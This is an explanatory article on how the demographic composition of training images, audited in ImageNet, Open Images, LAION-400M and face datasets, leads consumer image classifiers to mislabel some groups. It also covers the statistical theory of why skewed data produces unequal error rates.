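# How the demographic make-up of training images affects image classifiers in consumer products

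## How an image classifier is trained and put into a product

In 2015 Google Photos, an app that sorts a user's pictures by what they show, tagged photographs of two Black people as "gorillas". Such tags come from an image classifier, a program that assigns a picture one or more labels, each with a score for how well it fits. Phones use classifiers to make photo libraries searchable, cameras use them to recognise scenes, and skin-checking tools use them to sort pictures of moles and rashes. Engineers fit the classifier to a training set, a large collection of labelled or captioned pictures, rather than writing a rule for "beach" or "bicycle" by hand. The people in those pictures are rarely a representative sample of the product's eventual users. Researchers describe this imbalance using the dataset's demographic composition, which is the share of each group (by skin tone, gender, age or region)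 in the whole dataset and within each label. An unbalanced training set can lead to mislabelling, where a classifier attaches a wrong label to a picture, though several later steps affect whether a user ever sees the error.

### Collecting and annotating the pictures

ImageNet is probably the most influential such collection, and its construction is well documented. It holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Its builders took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English nouns into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a coffee table is a kind of table. For each set, they queried several image search engines, which returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query. To get more, they added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch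 and Italian (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

Only about 10% of the image search results were correct, according to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), a later examination of ImageNet by a team that included some of its builders. The builders therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look through the candidates for one category at a time and click on every picture that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture. A few votes were enough for "cat", while "Burmese cat" might need five. To set the number for each category, the builders had at least ten workers vote on an initial sample and used those votes to estimate how reliable a given level of agreement was. An independent group checked 80 mammal and vehicle categories and found that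 99.7% of the pictures contained the object.

That figure measures only whether the labels are correct. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that the label on an ImageNet picture is the category name the builders had typed into the search engine. Workers only confirmed or rejected that label, and their instructions told them to ignore clutter. If a picture in the "husky" batch shows a woman walking a husky, the worker clicks yes and nobody records anything about the woman. So even when the annotation is almost perfect, the search engines determine who appears in the pictures.

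Search engines also tend to return the most distinctive pictures of a thing. Yang, Qinami and colleagues found that the category "mother" consists mainly of women holding children, and they note that a search for Bahamians returns people in traditional costume. Workers add bias too, because people tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. When the visual evidence is weak, this produces annotation errors, meaning wrong labels given by humans rather than mistakes by the classifier.

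When researchers write "ImageNet", they usually mean a subset of 1,000 categories, chosen for an annual competition, with about 1.28 million training images. Only three of the categories are of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), but people also appear in images of other things, such as barber chairs, beer bottles and dogs. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, ran a face detector over the images, had crowd workers correct its output, and found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of the total. Faces appear in 59% of the images in clothing categories and 48% of those in musical-instrument categories, but under 2% of those in bird categories. The count leaves out anyone with their back to the camera, so the share of images with a person in them must be higher.

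Each of these images has one label, which nearly always names something other than the person in the picture. But the classifier receives the whole picture, and most of the pictures come from Europe and the United States, so the training set pairs certain kinds of people with certain objects without anyone intending it.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A modern classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that uses millions of adjustable numbers called weights to turn the pixels of a picture into a score for each label. In the simplest setting, the scores become probabilities that add up to 1, and training lowers the penalty $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label $y$. After each small batch of pictures, the training program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces this penalty. It goes through the full training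 set many times. Yang, Yau and colleagues used 90 passes in their experiments.

The penalty does not identify which part of the picture makes the label true. If a barber's customer helps to predict "barber chair", the classifier can lower the penalty by using the customer, just as it can by using the chair. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but is not what makes the label true.

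Yang, Yau and colleagues blurred every face they had found, then trained and tested networks on the blurred images. The share of test images for which the correct label was among the network's five best guesses fell by 0.4 percentage points on average, so average accuracy hardly depends on faces. This result does not rule out an effect from the people in the pictures, because hair, hands and clothing stayed visible, and five images in six had no face to blur.

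Few companies train a network from scratch for each task. A firm with a few thousand pictures of rashes has too little data to do so, but it can take a network already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and adapt it using its own pictures (fine-tuning). ImageNet has long served as the general dataset. The reasoning is that detectors for edges, textures and shapes are useful for almost any picture, so only the last steps need to be specific to the task.

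Apple's *On-Device Scene Analysis* describes a single pretrained network, the "backbone", that sits on the phone and feeds several small add-on networks, or "heads", which handle separate tasks such as tagging pictures, finding objects and filtering out photographs of receipts. Engineers freeze the backbone's weights and train only the heads. This saves space because the head that locates objects adds just 1 MB. Photo search, the selection of pictures for albums and scene recognition in the camera therefore all use the same pretraining. If the backbone represents some people poorly, all these features start from that poor representation.

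### Captions in place of categories

Until iOS 16, Apple pretrained its backbone on a few million pictures with category labels, including stock photographs. It then switched to a few hundred million pictures paired with text, and reports that mean average precision, a standard measure of tagging quality, rose by 10.5%. The newer backbone is a vision-language model, a type that became popular with OpenAI's CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP.

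CLIP consists of two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), the other does the same with a piece of text, and training pulls the vectors of a picture and its own caption together while pushing mismatched pairs apart. There is no list of categories at this stage. To make a classifier afterwards, a developer writes one phrase per label. *Cross-modality debiasing* (2024) gives the example of a pair of phrases for sorting portraits, one describing a photo of people with blond hair and the other a photo of people without it. Write $I(x)$ for the vector of picture $x$ and $T(t_k)$ for the vector of phrase $t_k$. The classifier then picks the label

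$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \, \cos\big(I(x),\, T(t_k)\big),$$

that is, the phrase whose vector points most nearly in the same direction as the picture's.

Two differences from ImageNet can affect who gets mislabelled. First, a developer can add or drop a label in seconds, and can use labels that no dataset builder would have approved, such as "criminal". Second, crowd workers no longer check the training data, as they did for ImageNet. CLIP's image-text pairs came from the internet "unfiltered and uncurated", in the words of Radford and colleagues, who say the models learn many social biases as a result. Some later developers do adjust the data. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP 2, a family of vision-language models from Google DeepMind, on a more diverse data mix with de-biasing techniques, and report improved fairness.

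### Labels, thresholds and release

Apple's photo search still used a fixed list of tags after the change of backbone, although the new model was open-ended. Apple's *Photos* (2019) reports that the list has more than a thousand classes, and a conference talk from the same year, Apple's *Understanding Images in Vision Framework* (2019), gives the rules for choosing them. A class must describe something visible, which excludes "holiday" and "festival". The rules also exclude controversial or offensive classes. They exclude occupations on the ground that no one description fits every engineer. The occupation rule is sensible for this subject, because a label without reliable visual content leaves the network little to learn except what the people in the pictures happen to look like.

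A company can also remove labels after release. Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" in its Cloud Vision service with words such as "person" because, it said, gender can't be inferred from appearance, according to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*. A company can make this kind of change to the output without retraining the model, in which case whatever the model learned about men and women stays in its weights.

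Developers next decide how confident the classifier must be before the app shows a label. Apple's network gives each class its own confidence between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and the app shows only labels whose confidence passes a threshold. A low threshold finds more of what the user wants but also produces more mistakes. In the talk's example, a search for motorcycles at a low threshold also returns mopeds, while a high threshold returns only motorcycles but misses many of them. Apple's *Classifying images for categorization and search*, a guide for app developers, warns that a classifier with a permissive setting may label an unclear picture of a bear "dog". Apple sets separate thresholds for each class using internal tests. Google's image labeler for app developers uses 0.5 unless the developer picks another value.

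A developer normally sets a label's threshold using error rates averaged over all test pictures, which can hide a high error rate for one group. A label's false positive rate is the share of pictures without the property that the classifier tags anyway. Suppose a company tests the label "statue" on 10,000 pictures with no statue in them, 200 of which show dark-skinned people. The classifier wrongly tags 10 of those 200 and 10 of the other 9,800. The overall rate is 0.2%, which looks acceptable, but the rate for pictures of dark-skinned people is 5%, about fifty times the rate for the rest. The company will ship the product with that threshold unless it calculates the rate for each group and has enough pictures in each to estimate it reliably.

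The model also has to fit on the phone. Apple chose a compact backbone that put the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 80.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a much larger one. Apple judged this good enough for its features. It says that it checks models for bias before shipping and fills gaps by collecting more pictures, including ones that cover the diverse appearance of subjects, poor lighting and older camera sensors. That is the right kind of check, but the article gives no error rates for any group, so an outsider cannot tell how well it works. The classifier runs on the device, and Apple's *Photos & Privacy* states that Apple does not access users' pictures or use them for research and development. This is good for privacy, but it also means that after release Apple will learn of a bad label in someone's library mainly when that person complains.

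### Two causes of mislabelling, and two that resemble them

Yang, Qinami and colleagues mention two ways a skewed training set does harm. Accuracy depends heavily on the number of examples, so a model does worse on kinds of images that were rare in its training set. Models also rely on whatever correlations the data contain.

A sparse-representation error is mislabelling that occurs because the training set held too few images of people like the one pictured. For example, a hypothetical photo app has the labels "baby" and "doll", and its training set includes thousands of babies, nearly all of them light-skinned. When new parents photograph their dark-skinned daughter asleep in a blanket, the app labels her "doll". The error occurs because the network had too few examples to learn to recognise dark-skinned babies reliably, not because the data linked dark skin to dolls.

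A learned association is a link between a group and a label that the model picked up from their pairing in the training data and uses as evidence for the label. Suppose the same app's training set has plenty of older women, but most of them appear in pictures labelled "knitting". When a user photographs her grandmother on the sofa with a phone in her hands, the app tags the picture "knitting" because of that pairing, not because the training set had too few older women.

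The two mistakes need different fixes. More pictures of dark-skinned babies should help with the first. More pictures of older women will help with the second only if they show the women doing something other than knitting; more pictures from the same source would make it worse. One training set can have both faults, with few pictures of a group and most of those concentrated under one or two labels, and a single wrong tag on a phone isn't enough to tell which fault caused it.

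A classifier with a fixed list of labels can output only labels on that list, so if the list includes a slur, the classifier can insult people however balanced its training images are. ImageNet inherited slurs from WordNet. Its builders had removed categories marked as offensive in their dictionary definitions, but this filter missed many. Yang, Qinami and colleagues reviewed the 2,832 categories of people in the full dataset and judged 1,593 of them potentially offensive. Apple's rule against offensive classes cannot prevent every insult, because a harmless label such as the name of an animal becomes an insult when the classifier applies it to a person.

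The camera can also cause errors. It usually sets one exposure for the whole frame, and against a bright window a dark-skinned face may come out with so little detail that a human viewer would struggle too. Apple's 2019 talk lists odd lighting among the reasons for low confidence. Adding more well-lit portraits to the training set will not restore detail that the sensor never recorded. But poor exposure and gaps in the training data can compound each other, since a network trained on few dark-skinned faces has probably been trained on even fewer in bad light.

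### Measuring skin tone

To find out whether errors fall more heavily on people with darker skin, researchers need a skin-tone scale, a fixed set of categories for skin colour. The older standard is the Fitzpatrick scale, with six types. Dermatologists designed it to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, which makes it a rough guide to how skin looks in a photograph. The Monk scale has ten tones and goes by perceived colour. A third option is to compute a value from the pixels, the individual typology angle:

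$$\mathrm{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right)\times\frac{180}{\pi},$$

where $L^*$ is lightness and $b^*$ the position between blue and yellow. The formula ignores the red-green axis altogether, and Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, blame it for systematic errors outside controlled lighting.

Human annotators also judge skin tone imprecisely. Matias and colleagues had annotators place 1,000 people on the Monk scale, using a ten-page protocol that forbade guessing skin tone from race. Pairs of annotators chose exactly the same tone 38.8% of the time and came within one tone of each other 88% of the time. This is precise enough to separate light skin from dark, but not to support a claim that a classifier does worse on tone 6 than on tone 5. Lighting can cause much larger errors than annotator disagreement does. A person at the darkest tone may look like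 tone 3 under intense light, so the team gave each person a single tone for all their pictures.

None of these scales measures race. Yang, Qinami and colleagues used skin colour, grouped as light, medium or dark, as a stand-in for race because it is easier to see in a picture, and many other researchers do the same. But people who identify as Black have a wide range of skin tones, as do South Asians and Latin Americans, and these ranges overlap considerably. A classifier may also respond to hair, facial features or dress, which skin-tone scales do not measure. If its error rate rises with darker skin, researchers still need data on who its users are before they can draw conclusions about Black users.

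## Who is pictured in the training datasets

ImageNet's labels record nothing about the people in its pictures, so researchers have to determine its demographic composition afterwards. With a million pictures or more to count, they usually use another model. Most published figures come from such models and include their mistakes.

### Counting faces in ImageNet

Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, made the first demographic count of ImageNet's 1,000-category subset. They ran a face detector over the training images and kept faces detected with a confidence of at least 0.9. A second network estimated each face's apparent age, and a third gave it a gender score between 0 and 1, which they split at 0.5 into male and female. By this count, 41.62% of the faces appear female. Men aged 15 to 29 are the largest group at 27.11%, and people over 60 make up 1.71%. The same method applied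 to ImageNet's categories of people gave 31.11% female and 4.47% over 60.

Individual categories are far more skewed than these averages, and a network could learn an association from skew within a label. About 94% of the faces in "barracouta" are male. Three other fish (gar, tench and sturgeon) are above 87%, presumably because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. "Barbershop", "bulletproof vest" and "assault rifle" are also about 90% male. The categories with the highest share of female faces include "brassiere", "bikini" and "lipstick", as well as "golden retriever" (88%), "cocker spaniel" (84%) and "Maltese dog" (82%).

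The figures for dog categories may be unreliable because face detectors can mistake animals for people. Yang, Yau and colleagues checked Amazon's face detector on 50 pictures from each of several mammal categories and found that it had wrongly marked 20 human faces among the Bernese mountain dogs, 12 among the Irish setters and 32 among the gorillas. Crowd workers then removed most of these errors. Dulhanty and Wong used a different detector, which they tested on a benchmark of human faces, and no person corrected its output. Some of the faces counted as women's in the "golden retriever" category may therefore be dogs'.

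### When the counting model is biased

The gender network is a bigger problem. Dulhanty and Wong tested it on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had balanced by gender and skin type. The network classified every man correctly, whatever his skin type. For women with the three darkest Fitzpatrick skin types, it was right only 69% of the time, so it would count about 31 of every 100 as men. For women with the darkest type alone, it was right 63% of the time. Dulhanty and Wong say that their annotations are biased and offer them as a baseline for later work.

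One might hope to correct the total for these errors. If $p$ is the true female share, $a_F$ the network's accuracy on women and $a_M$ its accuracy on men, the share it reports is

$$q = p\,a_F + (1-p)(1-a_M), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q + a_M - 1}{a_F + a_M - 1}.$$

The estimated share of women depends on which accuracies are used to adjust the network's count. On a general test set of faces, the network correctly classified 88.0% of women and 94.2% of men, which adjusts the reported 41.6% to about 44%. On the parliamentary portraits, the accuracies were 83.6% and 100%, which gives 50% and so no shortage of women. The first pair is probably nearer the truth, because ImageNet is unlikely to contain as many dark-skinned people as a benchmark built to include them. But that is a guess about the dataset's make-up, which an audit should measure. Using a biased model to look for bias is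 circular in this way, because the model's error rate depends on who is in the dataset. Choosing the accuracies properly would require knowing the skin tones of the people in ImageNet or having humans label a good sample of its faces.

The estimated share of women depends heavily on the model used. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, ran a different face-analysis toolkit over almost the same images and found 73,746 men and 26,840 women, which makes women about 27% of the total rather than the 42% in the first count. When they compared the two models category by category, the numbers of people agreed closely (a correlation of 0.97), but the correlation fell to 0.72 for a measure of gender skew and to 0.57 for average age. Both models find more men than women, which is probably right, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

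Both counts also missed most of the people in the images. The toolkit that Prabhu and Birhane used found 101,070 people and the earlier pipeline found 132,201, while the hand-corrected count by Yang, Yau and colleagues found 562,626 faces in a slightly larger set of images. Many of the extra faces are in crowds at sports matches. If the detectors missed some groups more often than others, the published shares contain a further error that correcting the gender network would not fix.

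Some of the finer patterns look believable. Prabhu and Birhane found that the people pictured with harps, cellos, oboes, flutes and violins skewed most strongly female, while those pictured with drums, banjos, trombones, trumpets and saxophones skewed male. This matches Western stereotypes, and they attribute it to the Western bias of the search engines that supplied the pictures. A gender-classification network would be unlikely to produce this pattern through errors alone, unless the instrument itself influenced its predictions.

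### ImageNet's categories of people, annotated by hand

Yang, Qinami and colleagues had people annotate the images. They decided against using a face detector to find the subjects first, because a detector that worked well only for some groups would have distorted the count. Human annotation is expensive, so they annotated only the part of ImageNet whose labels describe people.

Twelve graduate students, told to flag labels when in doubt, marked 1,593 of the 2,832 labels as potentially offensive, and these were set aside first. The Art Newspaper (2019) reports that 438 were offensive in any context, while the other 1,155 were "sensitive", a group that includes labels for religion, nationality and sexual orientation. The label "orphan", for example, is harmless in a dictionary but not as a guess about a stranger in a photograph. The flagged labels covered about 600,000 images.

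Crowd workers then rated how easily each of the 1,239 remaining labels brings an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Only 158 scored 4 or more. "Rock star" passed with 4.86 and "hobbyist" failed with 1.20. The scale isn't ideal for this purpose, since "daughter" scored 5.0 although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Yang, Qinami and colleagues suspect that raters were picturing their own daughters.

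The count covered the 139 surviving categories with at least 100 images, using 100 images drawn at random from each. Workers picked out the people who fitted the label, then marked their gender, skin colour (light, medium or dark) and age group. At least two workers had to agree on each mark, and the team discarded the answers of anyone who did badly on test questions. The team collected 109,545 judgments on 13,900 images.

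On average, 6.2% of the people pictured in each category had dark skin. The share was much higher for "rapper" (66.4%), "first lady" (51.9%) and "basketball player" (34.5%). The "first lady" figure comes mostly from photographs of Michelle Obama, whose husband was president when the team was building ImageNet. Since every category contributed the same number of images, these three of the 139 categories account for nearly a fifth of all the dark-skinned people in the sample. A classifier trained on these categories could therefore make errors on dark-skinned people because it has few examples of them, and could also learn to associate dark skin with the few categories where it is common.

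Human counting also has weaknesses. The marks apply to whole images, so a picture of several people can carry several skin colours. Workers judged skin colour by eye, from pictures taken under varied lighting. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) describes the "rapper" category as containing only Black men. That is hard to reconcile with the figure of 66.4% dark skin unless workers marked many Black men as "medium" or the description is imprecise. More seriously, the 6.2% figure covers only people in categories about people, so it does not directly measure those pictured in other categories, such as the man with the tench or the woman with the spaniel. None of these audits gives skin-tone shares for the 1,000-category subset.

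### What became of the filtering and balancing

The ImageNet team disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, while the study was under way, and left only the 1,000-category subset available. It put the filtering into effect two years later. In its announcement, the team reported removing 2,702 people categories (ImageNet, 2021). The category totals that Luccioni and Crawford give for the two versions (21,841 before and 19,167 after) imply that it removed 2,674, which is consistent with the 158 people categories that remained. By either count, the filtering removed about a million images. It did not change the 1,000-category subset.

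Deleting the categories did not remove all of their pictures from the dataset, because many had more than one label. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 such images still in the dataset under a different label. Some former "cover girl" pictures, for instance, remain under "G-string".

Few developers seem to have switched to the filtered version. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 models pretrained on the full ImageNet in timm, a popular library of computer vision models. Only one had used the filtered version, although 20 dated from after its release. About half had used Google's copy of the 2011 version, which still contained all the original categories of people. Luccioni and Crawford could not find out how many commercial products rely on either version.

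Yang, Qinami and colleagues proposed a web tool that would balance the groups in a category by deleting images from the larger ones. They doubted that collecting more pictures would help, since the same search engines would return the same kinds of people. They also did not want to publish the gender and skin colour they had recorded for individual pictures, because a wrong entry could distress the person shown. To stop users from working out how the team had classified particular people, the tool would also leave out 10% of the smallest group. If a category had 600 pictures and the smallest group was 30 pictures of people with dark skin, an equal split between light, medium and dark skin would keep 27 of each, or 81 pictures in all.

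Such a tool could weaken the link between a label and a group, because each group would make up the same share of the pictures. It could not fix sparse representation. In the example, the number of dark-skinned people falls from 30 to 27, and the network loses most of its other training pictures too. The team estimated that 117 categories were varied enough to balance by skin colour and 131 by gender. Yang and colleagues said in their 2019 announcement that they were implementing the remedies. However, the 2021 update does not mention the tool, and the project's page offers only the paper and related links, so the tool apparently never reached users.

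### Where the pictures come from

Location is in one respect easier to establish than gender or skin colour, because nobody has to judge a person's appearance. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to infer the country of origin of pictures in the full ImageNet and in Open Images, a collection of about 9 million pictures that Google released in 2016.

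| Dataset | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | about 45% | 1% | 2.1% |
| Open Images | over 32% | 1% | 2% |

Six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60% of the Open Images sample. China and India, then the world's two most populous countries, were so underrepresented that no plausible error in the method would reverse the shortfall.

The exact percentages are less certain. Shankar and colleagues could locate only about 2 million of the 9 million Open Images pictures, and a smaller proportion of ImageNet. They acknowledge that these pictures may not be typical of the rest. Clues from a web page may also indicate the page's location rather than where the photograph was taken. Country is only a rough guide to who is pictured, because the American photographs include Americans of every skin tone, in proportions that this method can't measure. The geographic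 figures are a good measure of exposure to different clothes, houses and ceremonies, which a classifier may need as much as a range of faces.

### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

The captioned collections used for vision-language models are hundreds of times larger than the ImageNet subset. LAION-400M consists of about 400 million image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers have used it to train open versions of CLIP. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the roughly 376 million pairs they could still download.

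The first step was to run an object detector that draws a box around each person, including people whose faces are hidden. It produced 276.8 million boxes. Boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels were removed, because below that size automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones. This left 199.9 million boxes. One person checked the detector's results on 200 images and found 82.5% correct. In 10% it had boxed something that was not human, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

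No existing classifier suited such messy pictures, so the team made one for race and ethnicity. They listed countries and other terms for seven groups (Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White) and selected images whose captions contained those terms. Three AI models that can read both pictures and text then labelled a million people per group, and the team kept only the cases where all three agreed. They took 25,000 examples of each group and added 25,000 that the models agreed were unclear. They used most of these examples to fine-tune the classifier, which reached 87.4% accuracy on examples held back from training. The gender classifier, built in much the same way, reached 97.2%.

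To compare the labels with human judgment, two people annotated 648 of the pictures. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. For race and ethnicity, the two people's labels had a kappa of 0.654. If they used the seven groups and "unclear" about equally often, they would agree on one picture in eight by chance, and a kappa of 0.654 means that they agreed on only roughly 70%. The classifier's average kappa against the humans was 0.638, so it does about as well as a person at this task.

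White people account for about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes are marked "unclear", and White people account for well over half of the rest. Men appear in about 42% of boxes and women in 35%.

The "unclear" boxes are the main obstacle to interpreting these figures. Most boxes cover less than a tenth of the image, so many show a small figure with no discernible features. The classifier also labelled boxes "unclear" more often than the human annotators did. The people in the "unclear" boxes may not resemble the rest. The classifier was also trained on examples on which three models agreed, so it may recognise people who look stereotypical of their group more readily than others.

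Errors also distort the counts for small groups more than for large ones. The human annotators often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. About 56 million boxes are labelled White. If the classifier had labelled another 1.7 million White people as Latino, equal to 3% of that number, it would have inflated a group that is only a small fraction of the dataset. White people would still have a large lead after such errors, but the ranking of the smaller groups might change.

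### Skin tone in face datasets

Matias and colleagues measured skin tone directly, but in face datasets rather than general image collections. They trained a network called SkinToneNet to classify people's skin on the ten-tone Monk scale and applied it to several datasets, including the widely used CelebA and VGGFace2. They found a skew towards lighter skin and no significant presence of tones 6 to 10 in any dataset. This held even for FairFace and FACET, both designed for fairness research, though those two had a reasonable share of tones 3 to 5. The lightest tone was also scarce.

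SkinToneNet estimates skin tone only roughly. On FACET, which was not used to train it, it matched the human annotators' tone 27% of the time and came within one tone 70% of the time, compared with 10% and 28% for random guessing. Its training data included pictures from CelebA and FairFace, so it may perform differently on those datasets than on others. Random errors are unlikely to have created the shortage of dark tones, though. When one group is common and its neighbour rare, most errors move pictures from the common group into the rare one, which makes the rare group look larger. A systematic tendency to classify dark skin as lighter would be more worrying, because it could create such a shortage.

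Whether a skin tone is underrepresented also depends on what the dataset is compared with. Matias and colleagues compare each dataset with an even split of 10% per tone. That is a sensible target for testing, because every group needs enough pictures for a reliable error rate, but no country's population is spread evenly over the Monk scale. For a consumer product, the natural comparison is between the dataset and the product's users. An app sold mainly in Nigeria would need a very different mix from one sold mainly in Norway.

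### From shares to errors

All these audits covered datasets that outsiders can download, but companies also train on private collections. Prabhu and Birhane point to JFT-300M, a Google dataset of more than 300 million images that outside researchers cannot inspect. Little can be learned from an audit of ImageNet about a photo app whose maker trained it on other images.

Even when a model is known to have been trained on an audited dataset, a group's share of the images does not determine the model's error rate for that group. Dark skin averages 6.2% in ImageNet's people categories, and Black people make up about 7% of the bounding boxes in LAION-400M. These measures are not the same, but the shares are similar while the quantities are very different. The 158 remaining ImageNet people categories have 133,697 images, of which 6.2% would be around 8,000, whereas 7% of the boxes in LAION-400M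 is about 14 million. Counting images cannot show whether accuracy for a group depends on the group's share or on the number of examples the network has seen. The two datasets should be about equally bad if accuracy depends on share, but LAION-400M could be adequate where ImageNet is not if it depends on the number of examples.

A model also does not necessarily learn the associations in its training images. A network trained on ImageNet could use the angler as evidence for "tench", or the fish could be distinctive enough that the angler adds nothing. Girrbach and colleagues found that LAION-400M pairs Black and Middle Eastern people with crime-related captions more often than their overall numbers would predict. A model could learn that link, but researchers have to test the trained model on pictures to find out whether it did. After their geographic count, Shankar and colleagues tested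 a classifier trained on Open Images and found that it recognised bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan less consistently than bridegrooms from the United States.

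## Theory of how skewed data produces errors

A group's share of the training pictures affects how well a network learns to classify that group's pictures during training, because the training program adjusts the weights to minimise the average error over all the pictures. The number of pictures of the group affects how well the trained network labels pictures that were not in the training set.

### What the average hides

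Write $\gamma_g$ for group $g$'s share of the pictures and $R_g$ for its average error. The error over everyone is then

$$R=\sum_g \gamma_g R_g .$$

Suppose, in a hypothetical training set, that dark-skinned people make up 2% of the pictures and that the network mislabels 20% of those pictures. Cutting that rate to 5% would be a large gain for those people, but it would lower the average error by only 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 percentage points. Lowering everyone else's error by 0.31 points would count just as much in training. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a low average error that coexists with a high error for a small group.

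The effect is strongest when one answer has to serve everybody. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, one group sits at −1 on a line and another at 1. The model must use a single point for both, and each group's penalty is its squared distance from that point. If the groups are the same size, the best point is 0. If the group at 1 shrinks to 2% of the total, the best point moves to −0.96, and the penalty is 3.84 for the small group and 0.0016 for the majority. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, the best point is −1 even when the group there is only slightly larger.

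A large neural network is seldom this constrained. It can often fit nearly every training picture, including the rare ones, so it can lower the average training loss without trading accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. The weighted-loss argument therefore applies best to compact models, such as those that have to fit on a phone, and to training that stops early. For a network that fits all its training pictures, the relevant measure is its accuracy on new pictures of the underrepresented group.

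Hashimoto and colleagues also show that the disparity can grow. In their simulation, users who get bad results tend to leave, and the next model is trained on data from those who remain. The model starts out similarly accurate for two groups of 1,000, but chance fluctuations favour one group, and after 500 rounds the other has almost vanished from the data. This feedback loop occurs only when a product's model is trained on data from its own users. Apple says it does not use people's libraries for development, so the loop would not affect it in this form.

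### Error as a function of the number of pictures

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a curve for the error on group $g$:

$$R_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g .$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training pictures from the group and $n$ is the total number. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own pictures can reduce. The second term falls with any extra picture, because a picture of a light-skinned cyclist still helps the network learn to recognize bicycles. Collecting more data of the same kind does not reduce the remainder $\delta_g$. The exponents $p$ and $q$ set how quickly the returns from extra pictures diminish.

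This example applies the curve to 100,000 pictures, 2,000 of them from the rare group, using the invented values $\sigma_g^2=2$, $\tau_g^2=3$, $\delta_g=0.02$ and $p=q=0.5$ for both groups. The rare group's error is 4.5% + 0.9% + 2%, or 7.4%, compared with 3.6% for the majority. Adding 2,000 pictures of the rare group lowers its error to 6.1%, while adding 2,000 of the majority instead lowers the majority's error by less than 0.02 percentage points.

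The first term depends on how many pictures the group has, not on their share of the dataset. LAION-400M, for example, has about 1,750 times as many boxes around Black people as ImageNet's people categories have pictures of dark-skinned people, though the shares are similar. If $p$ were 0.5 and the constants were the same for both datasets, the own-sample term would be about 42 times smaller for LAION-400M. The constants surely differ, because LAION-400M's pictures and captions are messier. Still, a low percentage in a very large dataset is less worrying than the same percentage in a small one, at least for sparse-representation errors.

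One might conclude from the weighted average that a developer who cares only about overall accuracy can neglect small groups. Rolf and colleagues show that this is wrong when the developer chooses what to collect. If the curve holds with the same $p$ for all groups, the training share that minimises the average error is

$$\alpha_g^*=\frac{(\gamma_g\sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h(\gamma_h\sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}} ,$$

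where $\gamma_g$ is now the group's share of the people who will use the model. With equal $\sigma_g$ and $p=0.5$, a group that makes up 2% of users should make up about 7% of the training set. The reason is diminishing returns: the majority's curve is already flat, while the small group's is still steep. But the curve is an assumption and not a law, and when Rolf and colleagues fitted it to real data, the constants differed between groups and the estimates were unstable. It is safer to trust its shape than any particular forecast from it.

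### Which part of the error more data can mend

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's error into noise, bias and variance:

$$\text{error}_g = N_g + B_g + V_g .$$

"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice. Suppose a company assembles 100 training sets in the same way, trains a network on each, and runs all 100 on one photograph of a dark-skinned baby. Variance is the share of networks whose label differs from the majority's. Bias is the error of the majority label compared with the best label anyone could infer from the photograph. Noise is the error that remains even in that best label, because the photograph does not contain enough information.

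If 30 of the 100 networks output "doll" and 70 output "baby", the majority is correct, so bias is 0, variance is 0.3 and the error rate is 30%. If 60 output "doll", the majority is wrong, so bias is 1. The other 40 are correct, so the formula subtracts the variance of 0.4 from the bias, which gives an error rate of 60%.

More pictures of the group reduce variance, and a model flexible enough to fit both groups reduces bias. Noise falls only if the developer measures something new. The underexposed face against a bright window, for example, is mostly a noise problem, which a second exposure might solve. Chen and colleagues prove that when two groups differ in noise, no model can give them equal error rates without extra information unless it adds bias or variance, which in practice can mean making the results worse for the better-served group.

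The remainder $\delta_g$ in the error curve consists of noise plus any bias that would persist with unlimited data. Chen and colleagues note that both are hard to estimate when the input is as complicated as a photograph, so developers can't easily tell how much of each they have. Variance is easier to measure, by retraining on resampled data.

Sparse representation can cause bias as well as variance. Variance makes errors look random from one trained network to the next. For a training set of a given size, bias by this definition compares the majority label across trained networks with the best possible label. In the "doll" example, if nearly every network trained on so few dark-skinned babies makes the same mistake, the shortage has caused bias.

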